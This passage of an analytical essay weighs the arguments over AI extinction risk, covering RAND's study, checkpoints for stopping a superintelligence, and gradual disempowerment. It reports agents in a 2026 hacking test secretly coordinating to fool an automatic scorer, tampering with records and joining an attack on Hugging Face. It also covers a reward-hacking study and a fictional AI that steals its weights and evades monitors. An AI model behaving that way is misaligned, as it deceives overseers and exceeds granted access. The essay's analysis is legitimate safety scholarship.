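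Thorstad points out that the conjecture is about domination but the proof is about avoiding shutdown, and an agent could resist being switched off without wanting to rule anyone. He also describes a variant he calls Dreamland, which replaces the single "off" state with a huge network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep. The agent can move among these states but never leave. Dreamland has more states than the rooms do, so the same theorem implies that the agent would tend to go there forever. Either the danger has an absurdly easy fix, or a clever agent would see that all of those states amount to being switched off. Thorstad finds the second more plausible, but it means that counting states is a poor way to predict behavior.

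His more fundamental objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, so we learn little about it by rearranging those values on paper. There are more ways to harm an old lady at a street crossing than to help her. A decent person helps because their upbringing never made harming her a real possibility, not because they were lucky enough to pick helping from a list.

Thorstad is right about the theorem, but the analogy with upbringing assumes that training will give an AI something like a decent character, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny. Their argument doesn't require the AI's goals to be random, only that those goals include too little concern for people. The formal work therefore does little to resolve the central disagreement, which is about what training produces.

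### The charge that the story fits any evidence

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers very little evidence that an advanced AI would turn against people. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company, so they have a stake in the answer. They reject the book's analogy between evolution and AI training because evolution can only select among whole genomes, whereas training adjusts each number in a model toward the behavior that engineers want. They also think the misbehavior the book cites looks more like ordinary human failings than alien drives. But a superintelligence with ordinary human failings could still do terrible harm, as a very powerful person could.

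The accusation in their title is more serious. Believers in the extinction argument can say that a model that misbehaves has the wrong goals, and that one that behaves well is biding its time, as MIRI expects a superintelligence to do until it can win. If both results count as confirmation, neither can test the theory.

When *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter objected to the demand to accept only empirical evidence, which Yudkowsky had criticized years earlier. Other defenders of the extinction argument reply that a prediction can be tested only against a rival prediction. People who feared extinction did predict that AI would become general and act as an agent when many others expected narrow tools. But if a critic expects the same powerful agents and a good outcome, no observation before the outcome will distinguish the two views, and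 the critic's optimism is just as hard to test.

This reply counts against confidence that things will go well, but it doesn't justify MIRI's confidence either. If the evidence cannot distinguish the two views, it cannot support a probability above 90 percent. The individual steps are easier to test than the conclusion. If training produces goals that match human wishes only in familiar settings, capable models should sometimes break rules they understand when the setting changes. If Thorstad is right about moral understanding, they should do so less often as they improve. Hidden motives make such tests harder, but researchers can often read a model's written reasoning as well as watch what it does.

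### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability that mistakenly included some impossible tasks. The company meant each agent to work alone, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

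The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that OpenAI's early account was that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test. METR's investigators later examined the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, relying heavily on AI to analyze them. But they found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them on tasks they could not do. The agents went to great lengths to defeat a check that OpenAI had never implemented.

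The agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought it would be useful and were inclined to help their peers. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents already active on the message board soon took part. One agent judged the activity malicious and declined, and a reader of the *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* admired it for this. Most of the agents had moral insight without enough moral motivation, a combination that Müller and Cannon thought defenders would struggle to establish. The incident also undermines Thorstad's question about tumors, since models can evidently recognize that an act is wrong and still do it.

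The evidence on instrumental convergence is mixed. The agents took access nobody had given them because it served their goal, as the third step predicts. But they were much less careful about preserving themselves. Some volunteered for experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, and several crashed or ended their own runs while gathering information for the other agents. At least a fifth showed interest in tampering with the records of what they had done. In the reasoning METR saw, the deception was always aimed at the automatic scorer, never at a person.

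A controlled study by Sumer Vaid, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), helps explain why so many agents might have joined. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. They could submit correct code that failed the test, report the fault, or cheat by writing code to pass it, which the instructions forbade. Seven percent of agents working alone cheated, compared with 33 percent of agents in teams during the first round, before any agent had seen what its teammates did. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When agents working alone read the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

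Vaid reports that cheating also spread among agents. In later rounds, each agent could open a file that listed its teammates' earlier code and labeled each piece as accepted or rejected. Behavior that changes this much with one sentence doesn't look like it comes from a fixed alien goal. But this is hardly reassuring, because people who deploy thousands of agents cannot control every sentence they read.

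Both sides can cite METR's findings as support. People who fear extinction see agents whose goals went wrong in training and who broke rules they understood. Their argument never required AI to be hostile, so the absence of hostility doesn't count against it. Skeptics see agents preoccupied with a test score, which showed no wish to harm people and often sacrificed their own interests to help one another. In Thorstad's analogy, the agents did rob the bank, though for very little gain. AI agents have now been observed pursuing power at other people's expense, but not to the point of disempowering humanity. METR's investigation did not cover whether the same agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced their behavior.

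## Whether an AI could kill everyone and where people could stop it

The last two steps of the extinction argument are that a superintelligence that wanted everyone dead could kill every human and that nobody would stop it. No existing AI is close to being able to do this. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report describes today's systems as incapable of making humanity lose control. An AI would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

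### RAND's three cases

The most direct test of the fourth step is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published in May 2025 at RAND, an American research organization best known for its work on nuclear strategy. Michael Vermeer explains the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove this hypothesis. They asked only whether an AI could kill every human if it tried, which let them avoid every dispute about goals and power-seeking.

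They examined nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and malicious geoengineering, which means changing the climate to do harm. They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. The world has a little over 12,000 warheads. Even if an AI launched all of them, there would be too few to hit everyone or to irradiate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. The result would be cataclysmic, but some people would probably survive.

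The team was less reassuring about pathogens. They could not tell whether a pathogen was likely to cause extinction, but wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility," as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves once they heard of the disease, and the AI would then have to reach every one. By then, so many workers would have died that the infrastructure today's AI runs on would almost certainly have shut down.

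Geoengineering gave the most awkward result for the team, which had set out to show that no extinction scenario exists. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, even if AI sped it up, because people could move, to the poles if necessary. But industry can make gases that warm the planet far more strongly than carbon dioxide and last for centuries, and enough of them would leave nowhere habitable. The team called this a true extinction threat and "a potential falsification of our hypothesis," but added that it was unclear what part an AI would play. Of the three cases, they ruled out one and left another undecided, and this one may refute the hypothesis for reasons that have little to do with AI.

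They also concluded that an AI would need four things, and that its attempt would fail if it lacked any of them:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and do not discover what it is doing
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers

Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally, though he opposes halting AI development on that account.

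MIRI would reject the requirement that an AI have extinction as its objective, because it expects people to die as a side effect of an AI's other projects. RAND and MIRI disagree because they make different assumptions about who is in charge. RAND's team held that nobody could overheat the planet by accident, since the work would be so large that whoever did it would have to hide it from human observers. An AI that already ran the world's industry would not need to hide the work, and it could make the planet uninhabitable without any ill will toward people, just as loggers destroy orangutans' habitat without any ill will toward orangutans. RAND's finding that extinction requires intent is therefore convincing if people still govern the world, but much less convincing if they have already lost control of it.

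### The last 800,000 people

There are about 8 billion people. An event that killed 99.99 percent of them would leave 800,000 alive, and Vermeer estimates that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. The event would have to kill 99.9999 percent to leave only 8,000 people, and about 99.99999999 percent to leave fewer than one on average.

A catastrophe that leaves 8,000 survivors kills 792,000 more people than one that leaves 800,000, which increases a toll of nearly 8 billion by about one part in ten thousand. But 800,000 people could repopulate the Earth, whereas 8,000 might be close to the minimum needed to do so. A catastrophe becomes an extinction only when the last tiny fraction of the population dies, so evidence that an AI could kill billions of people doesn't show that it could kill everyone.

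That last fraction is also the hardest to kill, because a disease's lethality describes only the people who catch it. If a disease killed everyone it infected, but one person in ten thousand never caught it, 800,000 people would still survive, and making it deadlier would not reduce that number. To kill them, the AI would have to find them in the most remote places on Earth after the power stations and supply lines had failed, which is why RAND's team insists that it must be able to operate without people.

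Survival also depends on where the survivors are. If the 800,000 were scattered at random, a city of a million would have about 100 people left, and most towns of 5,000 would have none. Many survivors would never find each other. Isolated communities that escaped the disease would do much better, because they would still have families, food and familiar ways of working together.

RAND's team concedes that the survivors might not last. A small population is more vulnerable to the next disaster, and if it had a 1 percent chance of dying out each year, it would have only a 37 percent chance of lasting a century. The review *Extinction of the human species* points out that some cataclysms of the distant past might wipe out humans if they happened now. A capable enemy could also combine several methods, so finding that one weapon would leave survivors does not show that a combined attack would.

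*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes disaster from extinction. It argues that to show AI could cause extinction, one must explain why intervention, survival, adaptation and recovery would all fail, with separate evidence for each. By that standard the extinction argument is incomplete, because its proponents explain why intervention would fail in much more detail than why scattered survivors would die out.

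### Methods nobody has thought of

RAND's team studied technologies that people already understand, but a superintelligence might invent others. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) reports that Yudkowsky and Soares compare fighting a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. An officer in 1825 could have shown correctly that no weapon then in use could destroy the regiment from over the horizon, and still have had no idea what modern artillery would do. Similarly, if three clever people fail to find a way to kill everyone, that is only weak evidence that something much cleverer would fail.

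This objection does little to weaken RAND's nuclear finding, which rests on quantities such as the number of warheads and the area of farmland. Greater intelligence alone would not increase the number of warheads, although an AI that controlled factories could build more. The objection is stronger where success depends on design and planning, as in the pathogen case, which RAND's team had already declined to rule out. It mainly adds the possibility of a technology outside the three cases.

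Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a superintelligence could build microscopic factories that copy themselves. They argue that it would use simulations, learn more from existing data, and use its earliest experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that this could greatly speed up research, but doubts that inventing such machines would be easy, particularly for an AI only moderately smarter than people. Nobody can rule out an unknown weapon or cite one as evidence. Anyone whose argument depends on such an invention should therefore be less confident of the fourth step than someone who could name a method that works, and MIRI's estimate of over 90 percent leaves very little room for that doubt.

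### Marcus's demand for a scenario

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of claims about AI, returned to the question of whether an AI could kill everyone two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had told the television host Anderson Cooper that humanity might not exist in five years. Marcus (2026) complained in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that Coxon did not explain how this would happen, and Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon did not say what anyone should do about it.

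Marcus is willing to suppose, for the sake of argument, that machines are superintelligent, that they want to take over the world, and that nobody can unplug them. Even then, he says, someone must explain how motive and intelligence add up to the death of every human being. He has never seen anyone who predicts extinction do this with any sophistication. In his view, they imagine a war between people and machines while knowing nothing about how wars work, and they constantly underestimate humanity. (He also thinks their alarm has enriched AI companies, which is a political complaint.)

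Josh Marshall agreed in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* that most of the insiders who predict extinction know very little about the relevant fields. This criticism is fair, because years of training language models teach a person very little about epidemics or the survival of remote villages. Marcus is right that experts in those fields should be asked, but they wouldn't necessarily dismiss the danger. RAND's researchers, who work on national security, began as skeptics and still could not exclude extinction in two of their three cases.

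Marcus still thinks AI could cause serious harm. In *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* (Briefly, 2023), he imagined people using AI to manipulate markets, Americans wrongly blaming Russia, and the dispute escalating into nuclear war. Asked about extinction, he said, "I don't know." If RAND is right that some people would survive even that war, Marcus can consistently fear it and reject the claim that everyone will die. In *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, his verdict on Yudkowsky and Soares's book was "Don't panic. Don't dismiss."

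The book does contain a scenario, though Marcus finds it weak and unconvincing. Over three chapters, an AI called Sable steals a copy of its own weights, runs where nobody is watching, gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. It later improves itself into a true superintelligence, builds self-copying factories and covers the Earth with power plants. Any story this detailed is very unlikely to come true exactly as told, so flaws in it do not refute the general claim. But the order of events matters, because the plague lasts for years without killing everyone and Sable gains control while people are still alive. The scenario therefore does not depend on a single blow that leaves no survivors, which is what RAND's team looked for.

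### Control first, extinction later

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that raises public awareness of such dangers, made this the center of its reply to RAND. Conquerors rarely kill everyone they want to rule. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or roughly one person in 8,000 nationwide. The same share of today's world population would be about a million people, whereas RAND's team asked how an AI could kill all 8 billion. The Observatory also argues that an AI with lasting control could cause extinction by any means and at any pace, because nobody could interrupt it.

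The Observatory's reply is better than the appeal to unknown weapons. It removes the requirements that made RAND's scenarios so hard, since an AI in control doesn't need to hide and can take as long as it likes to reach an isolated village. But defenders of the extinction argument then have to show that the AI's control would last and that the AI would have a reason to use it to kill. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* reports wide agreement among AI safety advocates that a superintelligence could and would seek to dominate the world, but describes the claim that extinction would follow as "more controversial".

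The Dutch example is weak evidence for the first point, because outside armies ended the occupation after five years. A world ruled by AI would have nobody outside it to help, so liberation might be impossible, but a quick surrender does not show that. The AI would have to keep control of billions of people who had stopped fighting but might still have hope.

Unlimited time makes extinction likely only if the danger does not fade. If people living under an AI faced a constant 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, the chance that they had died out would reach about 63 percent after a thousand years and more than 99 percent after five thousand. But if the risk was 1 percent in the first century and halved in every century after that, the total risk would stay below 2 percent forever. An AI that gradually took over all the farmland would resemble the first case, while one that found people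 harmless and had no use for their land might resemble the second. The outcome depends on the AI's goals, which RAND's team had set aside.

Permanent loss of human control would be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense, whether or not people were later killed. If extinction would come long after a takeover, the takeover would be the last event people could prevent. So although the survivor arithmetic is a good objection to the claim that everyone dies, it gives little reason to feel safe.

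### The checkpoints argument

Whether people could prevent a takeover is the fifth step. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent and tamperproof "Doomsday Computer" was simple: "don't build one." In 2016, Eric Schmidt, who then chaired Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to exterminate them and turn off the computers. (By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk himself, mainly because of malicious use.) Swoboda and colleagues turn remarks like these into an argument with premises:

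1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after passing several distinct checkpoints.
2. The checkpoints include building it, giving up control of the resources it needs, fully automating the economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and failing to shut it down.
3. At any checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
4. Therefore people can prevent the threat by making the right decisions.

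The five checkpoints can give false comfort, because each is only an opportunity to stop a dangerous AI and may fail. Suppose each has an even chance of working. If the chances are independent, the AI gets past all five only about 3 percent of the time. But if one skill, such as deceiving people, decides the outcome at every checkpoint, an AI that gets past one gets past them all. It then succeeds half the time, and the extra checkpoints add nothing. Critics who object when MIRI treats the steps to extinction as linked should also ask whether the ways to stop it are linked.

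### Once a superintelligence exists

Most of the five checkpoints come after someone has built the system. The best argument that they would work is that an AI would depend on people. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues, all AI researchers, made this argument in 2023 in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas is also a vice president at Google. They say that one species wipes out another by competing for resources, hunting, or changing the environment, and that superior intelligence doesn't decide the outcome. In the Late Devonian period, for example, spreading plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to kill three quarters of all species, many of which were more intelligent than plants.

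Richards and colleagues argue that an AI does not compete with people for resources, because it depends on people to supply them. People mine and ship the metals, make the chips, lay the cables and run the power plants. In their view, a superintelligence would understand this and want to preserve humanity, which would be as vital to it as oxygen-producing plants are to us. It could do without people only after machines had taken over the whole supply chain, from the mine to the finished chip. They expect that to take a long time, because robots improve more slowly than software. They see each major step as a chance for people to reconsider and as a warning sign that a hypothetical danger is becoming real.

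An AI that depended on people would have a reason to keep alive only those it needed. If 80 million workers could run the mines, factories and power stations, that would be 1 percent of humanity, and the reason would last only until machines could do their jobs. A patient AI would not have to force anyone to automate the economy, since companies already want to do so and would welcome its help. The argument from dependence also assumes that the AI looks after its own future. Some of the agents in OpenAI's test in July 2026 gave up their own runs to help others. An AI with as little regard for its own future might destroy the power grid it needed.

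It would then stop working before it had killed everyone, so dependence is a much better argument against extinction than against catastrophe. It also supports the last item on RAND's list. The plant example helps the skeptics less, because plants had no objective at all and still caused a mass extinction as a side effect of changing the atmosphere. MIRI expects AI to cause extinction also as a side effect.

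Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints would probably fail. A superintelligence could make money on financial markets, sway public opinion and break into computer networks through flaws nobody else had found. It could store copies of itself in many places. It might also become so entangled with power grids and banks that switching it off would do great damage, or it could threaten to cause such damage. Richards and colleagues had foreseen that an AI might trick people into building what it needed, and they recommend training and software like those companies use against phishing. These measures are sensible against today's scams but would offer little protection against a system that persuades better than any human can.

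Still, Swoboda and colleagues support only part of their argument. Money, hacked accounts and loyal followers might let an AI escape an off switch, but by themselves they wouldn't give it a chip factory that runs without workers. Swoboda and colleagues infer the rest from the definition of superintelligence, arguing that anything so capable would probably find a way to acquire resources without human help. But a definition cannot establish that such a way exists. If "superintelligence" means an AI that can overcome any physical obstacle, then it becomes harder to build, and the first step of the extinction argument is less likely to be true.

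Kraus also argues that a superintelligence would face more than 8 billion people and perhaps billions of capable AI agents, some of which could be on the human side. He suggests using small, fast models to read the memory, outputs and messages of larger ones for signs of scheming. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the agents might cooperate with each other and exclude people. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 supports their answer, because most of the agents already active on the message board joined the attack. But those agents all worked for one company on similar tasks, and nobody had assigned them to watch each other. Kraus argues that alignment might not have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion. It would still have to be better than it was in the agents that joined the attack.

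### Before anyone builds one

Swoboda and colleagues find the checkpoint before a superintelligence exists more promising than the others, because people do not yet face an opponent who can outwit them. It works only if people can tell that they are about to build something dangerous, and if everyone who could build it agrees not to.

Recognizing the danger is difficult because models acquire abilities that their developers did not predict. Researchers have tools for studying what happens inside a model, but those tools sometimes give plausible but wrong explanations. The agents in OpenAI's hacking test communicated even though staff had not intended them to, but investigators could read the messages afterward and learn a good deal about why the agents had acted as they did. Sable's story also includes a clue, when Sable starts thinking in a language that its makers' interpreters don't understand.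 Kraus remarks that more cautious researchers would treat this as a warning. Better security at the company could have stopped Sable from stealing a copy of itself, and better security at the laboratories could have prevented the plague.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people cannot rely on lessons from weaker AI systems, because any AI they can safely test is one that could not kill them if the test failed. In their view, expecting the same methods to work on a more powerful AI is like expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed its tests on Earth. Kraus replies that they never explain why the divide between safe and deadly systems should be so sharp. There might be a threshold beyond which AI becomes far more capable, as humans became far more intelligent than chimpanzees. If there is no such threshold, people would learn something about each generation of AI from the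 one before, which could also help them make it safer.

Gradual progress would help only if people learned fast enough. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can monitor, restrain and interrupt. They warn against reading too much into the gap's growth, because safeguards may still be more than adequate as it widens, and a gap that stays the same may already be unsafe. Neither side of the gap has an agreed unit of measurement. But METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, which would give people about half as long to study each increase in ability before the next one arrives.

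Kraus also objects that society in Sable's story fails to notice the danger. Sable's makers do no real safety testing, no country has meaningful AI rules, and intelligence agencies blame human hackers for its attacks. Yet when the story begins, Sable can already solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Kraus was right that society would notice, since by then METR had studied Anthropic from the inside and Coxon's warning had drawn wide public attention.

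People may notice the danger and still fail to stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks," and Swoboda and colleagues give an example. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months. No leading company did. Swoboda and colleagues question whether companies that would not pause when there was relatively little money to lose would do so when the stakes are highest.

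That example is now out of date. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after one of them gained limited access to the internet, as the company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Dario Amodei announced in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Companies can evidently stop at a checkpoint even when it costs them money. But each company decided only for its own models, and the checkpoint argument requires everyone who could build a superintelligence to hold back. The AI Futures Project modeled Anthropic's delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, and its median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days.

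## Collapse by accumulation and gradual loss of human influence

The checkpoints argument assumes that at some moment people could recognize a dangerous AI and stop it. In two well-known accounts of AI disaster, that moment may never come, because no AI tries to take over. Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes how many smaller harms could weaken a society until it collapses. Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that keeps running, perhaps very well, while its people lose their say over its direction. Either outcome would be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense if nobody could ever reverse it.

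### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The decisive hypothesis is that an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The accumulative hypothesis is that a series of smaller disruptions would gradually weaken society "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse." These disruptions include disinformation, hacking, mass surveillance and job losses. Researchers usually treat them as social problems and study them separately from existential risk, which Kasirzadeh thinks is a mistake because enough of them together could become an existential risk.

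Ord seems to exclude this possibility. In a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, he reserves the word "catastrophe" for one decisive moment, so a series of harms that is ruinous only in total does not count. Taken literally, his usage means humanity could lose its whole future without an existential catastrophe, as long as the loss was slow enough. Kasirzadeh's comparison with climate change makes this restriction look odd, because each emission of greenhouse gas is minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

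To explain how small harms could add up, Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a connected whole affect one another. A collapse starts with a local fault, such as a bug in an AI model. The fault spreads to whatever depends on that model, as one failed power station can bring down much of a grid. It may also grow as it spreads. One AI system may build on another's false output and add its own errors, or the effects may reinforce their cause. For example, a government expands surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance. If enough of these processes run at once, society may reach a threshold beyond which even a small shock transforms it.

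Simple arithmetic shows how such a threshold could exist and why people might not see it coming. Suppose that each failure causes r further failures on average. If r is 0.5, one initial failure leads to an average total of two failures, including the first. If r is 0.8, the total is five, and if r is 0.95, it is twenty. If r is 1 or more, the average total grows without limit. Raising r from 0 to 0.5 only doubles the total, while raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 multiplies the total by five.

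AI could raise r by connecting systems that used to be separate. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, gives the example of a food system that relies on AI for irrigation, pest control and logistics, where a failure in one could quickly spread to the others. The danger increases when many organizations use similar technology, because they are likely to share faults.

A takeover and an accumulative collapse differ in source, spread and speed. A takeover starts with one superintelligence, which can reach nearly every important system and uses each gain to make the next. In an accumulative collapse, the damage comes from many AI systems, none of them necessarily very capable. Each disturbs only the systems it touches, and society may partly recover at times, but becomes less and less able to cope with new disruptions. The build-up could take decades even if the final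 collapse took weeks.

Writers do not yet agree on what "decisive" and "accumulative" mean. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses "decisive" for any sudden collapse of connected systems and "accumulative" for the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Kasirzadeh would call a sudden collapse accumulative if smaller harms had led up to it.

### A collapse in 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the mechanism with a thought experiment set in 2040, which she does not present as a forecast. In it, deepfakes and personalized propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices such as refrigerators, and networks of hijacked devices attack power grids. Private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. People can no longer tell whether a message comes from someone they trust. Both democratic and authoritarian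 governments watch their citizens, who censor themselves even when nobody is looking, and AI profiling singles out some people for unfair treatment. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable. People riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks make more mistakes as conditions get further from normal. Governments are too busy with crises at home to respond together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

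The scenario shows well how one problem can remove the defense against another. People cope better with a blackout if they trust official instructions, and rival countries can contain a market crash more easily if they cooperate. But it is a poor example of a small shock causing a fragile society to collapse, because simultaneous attacks on the grids of three continents would be a disaster for any society. Kasirzadeh also says that irreversible collapse is a real possibility after the war and dysfunction that end the scenario, but she doesn't explain what would keep the survivors from rebuilding.

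### Whether the collapse would be permanent

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that today's world is far more connected than any past civilization, so a failure in one region can quickly spread worldwide, as COVID-19 did.

This explains why a collapse might spread everywhere. A worldwide collapse would also be harder to recover from than a local one, because no unaffected neighbor could send food or engineers. But recovery might still be possible, and COVID-19 is a weak example of lasting collapse because the world economy recovered from it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that recovery requires only that people keep or restore enough capacity for a viable future, not that they rebuild today's institutions or technologies. The accumulative hypothesis therefore needs an account of how a collapse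 would permanently destroy that capacity, just as the extinction argument needs an account of how the last survivors would die.

Another objection is that nobody could track how so many small disruptions add up, so the hypothesis is of little practical use. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic and that it calls for better monitoring, including for signs that a threshold is near. She acknowledges that researchers still have to model the feedback loops, check the models against historical data and experiments, and locate the thresholds. Until they do, the hypothesis will be hard to test, because almost any bad news about AI seems to support it and a good year could count as one of the partial recoveries. Kasirzadeh may be right that there is "no inherent reason" to consider it less plausible than a takeover, but both could still be unlikely.

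### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues give more weight to the less visible fact that these systems have never been able to run without people. If AI can do what people do, but better and more cheaply, that dependence ends, and the benefits that came with it may end too.

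Businesses make what people want because people can pay for it, mostly with money they earn by working. In the United States, payments for labor have stayed at around 60 percent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP. If AI does the work, people lose their wages and businesses have less reason to cater to them. This can happen without anyone intending it, since a company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose to one that lets AI decide faster. People also have less reason to train for a job they expect AI to take, so employers may run short of skilled workers and turn to AI even sooner.

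Governments have depended on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials, which helps explain why they built schools and extended political rights. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes from AI companies to one funded by oil revenue, which can give less attention to its citizens. Even dictators have needed human police and soldiers, who can refuse orders. If AI did those jobs, mass protest would be much less effective.

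Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. The argument about culture is that this limit weakens if AI systems can also create and spread ideas. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a moody and occasionally hostile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in 2023. News stories and posts about Sydney ended up in the training data of later models, and even models from other companies can now adopt the persona after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it shows that a pattern of behavior can spread from one AI to another without anyone planning it.

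Kulveit and colleagues argue that when people lose influence in one area, it becomes harder for them to keep it in others. A government could try to protect people from the economy, for example by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, but people would then rely on the state for their money just when the state had stopped relying on them. AI companies could also spend their growing profits on lobbying for weaker rules and on making the public more comfortable with AI, which would increase their profits further.

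Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may get richer while their share of control shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. To illustrate relative disempowerment, suppose people direct 95 percent of the economy and AI systems 5 percent, and the human part grows by 2 percent a year and the AI part by 20 percent. After fifty years, people would have about 2.7 times as much as at the start but would direct less than 1 percent of the economy. Relative disempowerment could lead to absolute disempowerment because people would have to bid for scarce land and energy against AI systems with more than a hundred times their resources.

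Gradual disempowerment is an alternative to the takeover story, but it could also end in extinction. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 50 percent chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI and then die out through pollution, exhausted resources or war. He thinks this would probably happen once automated industries could sustain an economy without people. That resembles RAND's condition that an AI must be able to keep running without human maintainers. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz treats this process as the default once superintelligence exists, even if AI systems do what their users want, and thinks humans would be unlikely to survive it for long.

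### Who would own the machines

My fifty-year example assumes that the fast-growing part of the economy belongs to AI.

 

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic who likes much of the paper rejects this assumption. If AI does the work and earns no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. Even if AI systems did earn wages, people could tax them at more than 50 percent and share out the proceeds. The critic expects a small number of owners, executives and officials to gain enormous power, possibly without planning to. That would be bad for everyone else, but people would still be in charge. The critic guesses that disempowerment of all humans by AI that does what people want is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

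Commenters on the forum LessWrong raised a similar problem when discussing *Gradual Disempowerment*. One asked for one concrete story in which every step is plausible and AI ends up in control, rather than a group of shareholders or dictators. The commenter asked how the shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and why no politician would win an election by promising to stop the economy from building golden statues for AI while people starved.

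In reply to the critical essay, Kulveit argued that owning something is different from controlling it. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has little say in how the government spends them. Property rights also last only as long as the state enforces them. Old wealth may not carry over into a new economy either. England's landed aristocracy, for example, began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Kulveit expects an AI that works for a government or a company to serve the institution rather than the person who nominally runs it.

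Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power gently. The English beheaded Charles I and overthrew James II, the French executed Louis XVI, and later British kings gave up their remaining power partly because they knew this history. That looks more like a takeover than gradual drift. The objection is good because it shows that people with power usually fight to keep it. But the modern king illustrates Kulveit's narrower point that a formal title can outlast control by centuries.

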